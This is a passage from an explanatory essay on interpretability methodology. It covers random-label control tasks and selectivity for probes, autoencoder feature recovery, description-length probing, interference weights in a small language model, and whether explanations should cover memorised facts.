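Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check directly whether the autoencoders' dictionaries contained those features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all the most common ones, and the best found 43%.

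Heap and colleagues show that an autoencoder can get good scores on a language model that has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues use a trained language model and restrict the autoencoder's learning instead. They show that the autoencoder can still get fairly good scores, but the language model contains a lot of learned content, which even a partly random dictionary may pick up.

### Probes with random labels of their own

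Researchers also train probes to find out whether a network's activations encode a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy can be misleading because, with enough examples, the probe itself can memorise that "walk" is a verb, even if the network does not represent grammar.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies it to part-of-speech labels, sets out the two steps. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabels the whole text accordingly. "Walk" might now be a preposition wherever it occurs. Because each word keeps its label, a probe can get the labels right in new sentences, but only for words it has memorised. (If every occurrence had its own random label, no probe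 could beat chance on new text, and the control would reveal nothing about memorisation.)

The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on random labels, while another scores 96% and 70%. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its result is much better evidence that the network represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain multilayer probes, often did not make them more selective.

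The control assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method has no separate classifier and instead uses a trained prompt to get the label from the language model itself. It scored 74.48% on the random labels, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real ones. Its low selectivity would make it a poor probe, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Success on random labels also depends partly on the network, because a probe can learn a word-by-word list of labels more easily when the network's activations keep words clearly distinct.

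Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with code length, the number of bits needed to send the labels using a probe when the sender and receiver both have the network's activations. Code length can distinguish a probe trained on real labels from one trained on random labels even when both have the same accuracy. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 45 possible labels, a random assignment contains 10,000 × log₂ 45, or about 54,900 bits, and almost no code can send it in fewer. The real labels may follow a rule that the probe learns from a few hundred words, after which the remaining labels take few bits to send.

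Voita and Titov say that code length accounts for the effort needed to reach a given accuracy, measured as either the size of the probe or the number of examples. This is the effort of extracting content from a network rather than training it in, and less effort is better.

Control tasks are still standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe, and newer studies adapt the control to shortcuts that could inflate their probes' scores. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when the researchers insert them elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among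 states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### Comparisons that do find a difference

The pretraining experiments showed that networks trained on random labels learn some structure, so a method that finds something in them is not necessarily failing. A good method should find something different from what it finds in networks trained on true labels, and two studies from 2019 looked for such differences directly.

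Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, asked whether networks trained separately on the same data end up alike. They trained two copies of VGG11 from different initial weights, along with a larger VGG network and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10 with true labels. They trained another four on random labels. For each class, they then searched for the image that the first network assigned to that class most strongly, and showed it to the other networks. An unrestricted search tends to produce meaningless patterns, so they searched only among images from a generator trained to imitate CIFAR-10. The dissimilarity of two networks f and g is

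(1/C) Σⱼ KL( f(xⱼ) ‖ g(xⱼ) ),

where C is the number of classes, xⱼ is the image found for class j, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions.

The networks trained on true labels agreed closely, even across designs, while those trained on random labels disagreed strongly even when only their initial weights differed. When only some of the labels were random, disagreement grew with their share. Gu and Tresp say that networks learn in one way but can memorise in many.

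Networks trained on true labels agree with each other more on the generated images than networks trained on random labels do, but this does not show that they work the same way internally. The experiment compares outputs, and the generated images are new to all the networks. Networks that recognise most ships will agree on a typical ship because they classify it correctly, though they might do so by different internal routes. Random labels do not determine how a network should respond to a new image, so two memorising networks can reproduce the same training labels and still disagree on all other images. Agreement on new inputs is still a useful sign of learned content, and it can be checked without knowing any true labels.

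In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) trained an Inception network on photographs of textures. They then used linear regression on the activations of its inner layers to predict simple properties of a photograph, such as the share of orange pixels. The table gives the average squared error on photographs left out of the regression. Energy and correlation are standard measures of texture.

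| Network | Cyan | Orange | Energy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 200,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Trained on random labels | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Trained on true labels | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

The memorising network had the lower error for two of the four properties, so the probe errors did not reliably distinguish it from the network that had learned to recognise textures. The errors did distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, but the gap is suspiciously large. A share of pixels lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of at most 0.25. An error of 200,000 suggests that the regression failed on the untrained network's activations, not that they contained no information about colour.

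Graziani and colleagues found a clearer difference by comparing layers. They trained perceptrons with six hidden layers on MNIST with varying shares of random labels, then probed the layers for properties of each digit's shape, such as its area. Predictions got worse as the share of random labels rose, and the decline was larger in deeper layers. In the first layer the share made no difference, so probing only that layer would have missed the effect. This fits Maennel and colleagues' finding that early layers learn the structure of the images while later ones specialise in the memorised labels.

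### What should an explanation leave out?

Researchers who use these controls assume that an explanation should cover general content and ignore the rest. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan* (2025) that researchers can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. At the coarse extreme, a table of which words tend to follow short sequences of words accounts for most of the gap in loss between an untrained language model and a large modern one, but nobody would accept the table as an explanation of the modern one. At the other extreme, a complete explanation would have to cover every accidental detail that came from the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

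Vaintrob rejects the compromise of explaining everything that lowers the training loss, because memorising examples lowers it too. Networks often seem to need only a fraction of their capacity for general rules, and each unused direction in weight space can store roughly one training example. Such an explanation would then have to describe thousands of memorised examples and why they do not interfere with the rules.

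Explaining only what lowers the test loss is better, and would exclude a network that has memorised random labels, but it doesn't settle every case. If fans have posted the same line from an obscure novel on a few dozen websites, the line will probably occur in both the training and test data. Memorising it then lowers the test loss, even though the line is less general than a rule of grammar. Vaintrob sees a spectrum between memorising and generalising, and thinks a researcher should choose a point on it.

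Vaintrob proposes choosing that point by making the network slightly worse in a controlled way. The researcher picks a somewhat higher loss and uses gradient descent with added noise, the technique behind the local learning coefficient, to find random weights near the trained ones that have that loss. Anything that takes a lot of information but lowers the loss only a little should disappear early. The researcher then repeats the interpretability experiment on the degraded network, and a result that survives is more likely to concern something general. A simple test of the method would be to apply it to a network trained on random labels, where the memorised labels should disappear and leave nothing useful for predicting labels. He is unsure whether loss is the best measure of precision, partly because a network can change its loss just by becoming more or less confident.

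Some connections in a network don't even help with the training data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) examines these in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. The model's vocabulary of 4,096 tokens allows about 16.8 million direct links from one token to the next. These links all pass through a list of 256 numbers, and the weights into and out of that list total only about 2.1 million, so training cannot set each link independently. Strengthening useful links also changes others, and the useless or harmful links that result are called interference.

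For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after the token "IN", but the strongest direct link from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone who read the largest weights as rules would conclude that the model had learned a spelling that doesn't exist.

Turner and colleagues therefore rate each link by two other quantities. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The link to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest links from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it, and its small effect is harmful. They expand the whole model into 331 million links of several kinds, and removing the least effective 70% raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats. For comparison, the trained model's loss is 4.94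 nats lower than the loss from guessing all tokens with equal probability.

An explanation can safely leave those links out, but many remain. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the links, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is to describe the model in different units rather than to find a better way of ranking the current ones.

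A weight's measured helpfulness also depends on the examples used. Weights that store memorised random labels would help a lot on the training photographs but not on new ones, so identifying learned content this way requires new examples, as with the excess description length.

### Memorised facts are content too

One objection to this approach is that memorised information is also something the network has learned. Someone checking a language model for private information would want an explanation to include a memorised telephone number, and leaving out whatever looks like memorisation would hide it. Even the network trained on random labels does something that needs explaining. It gives 50,000 photographs the labels on a particular list, and it must use some feature of each photograph to do so.

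The objection is right that memorised facts are not noise in the way that interference is. Removing an interfering link leaves the model as good or better, but removing a stored telephone number leaves it unable to answer a question about that number. The value of a stored fact, like that of the lost list of labels, depends on whether someone will need it.

An explanation can also describe a store of facts without listing them. Vaintrob suggests something like this for the obscure quotations, where noting that the model contains passages of a certain kind would be enough. For the random-label network, a good explanation might be that the early layers respond to edges and colours and the later layers hold about 166,000 bits of arbitrary labels. Someone who needs a particular label can run the network to get it.

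Even researchers who want to explain memorised facts still need the controls. An explanation of why a network labels one photograph "frog" should depend on whether the network has learned what frogs look like or has stored the answer for that photograph. A method that gives the same explanation in both cases can't be used to study either.
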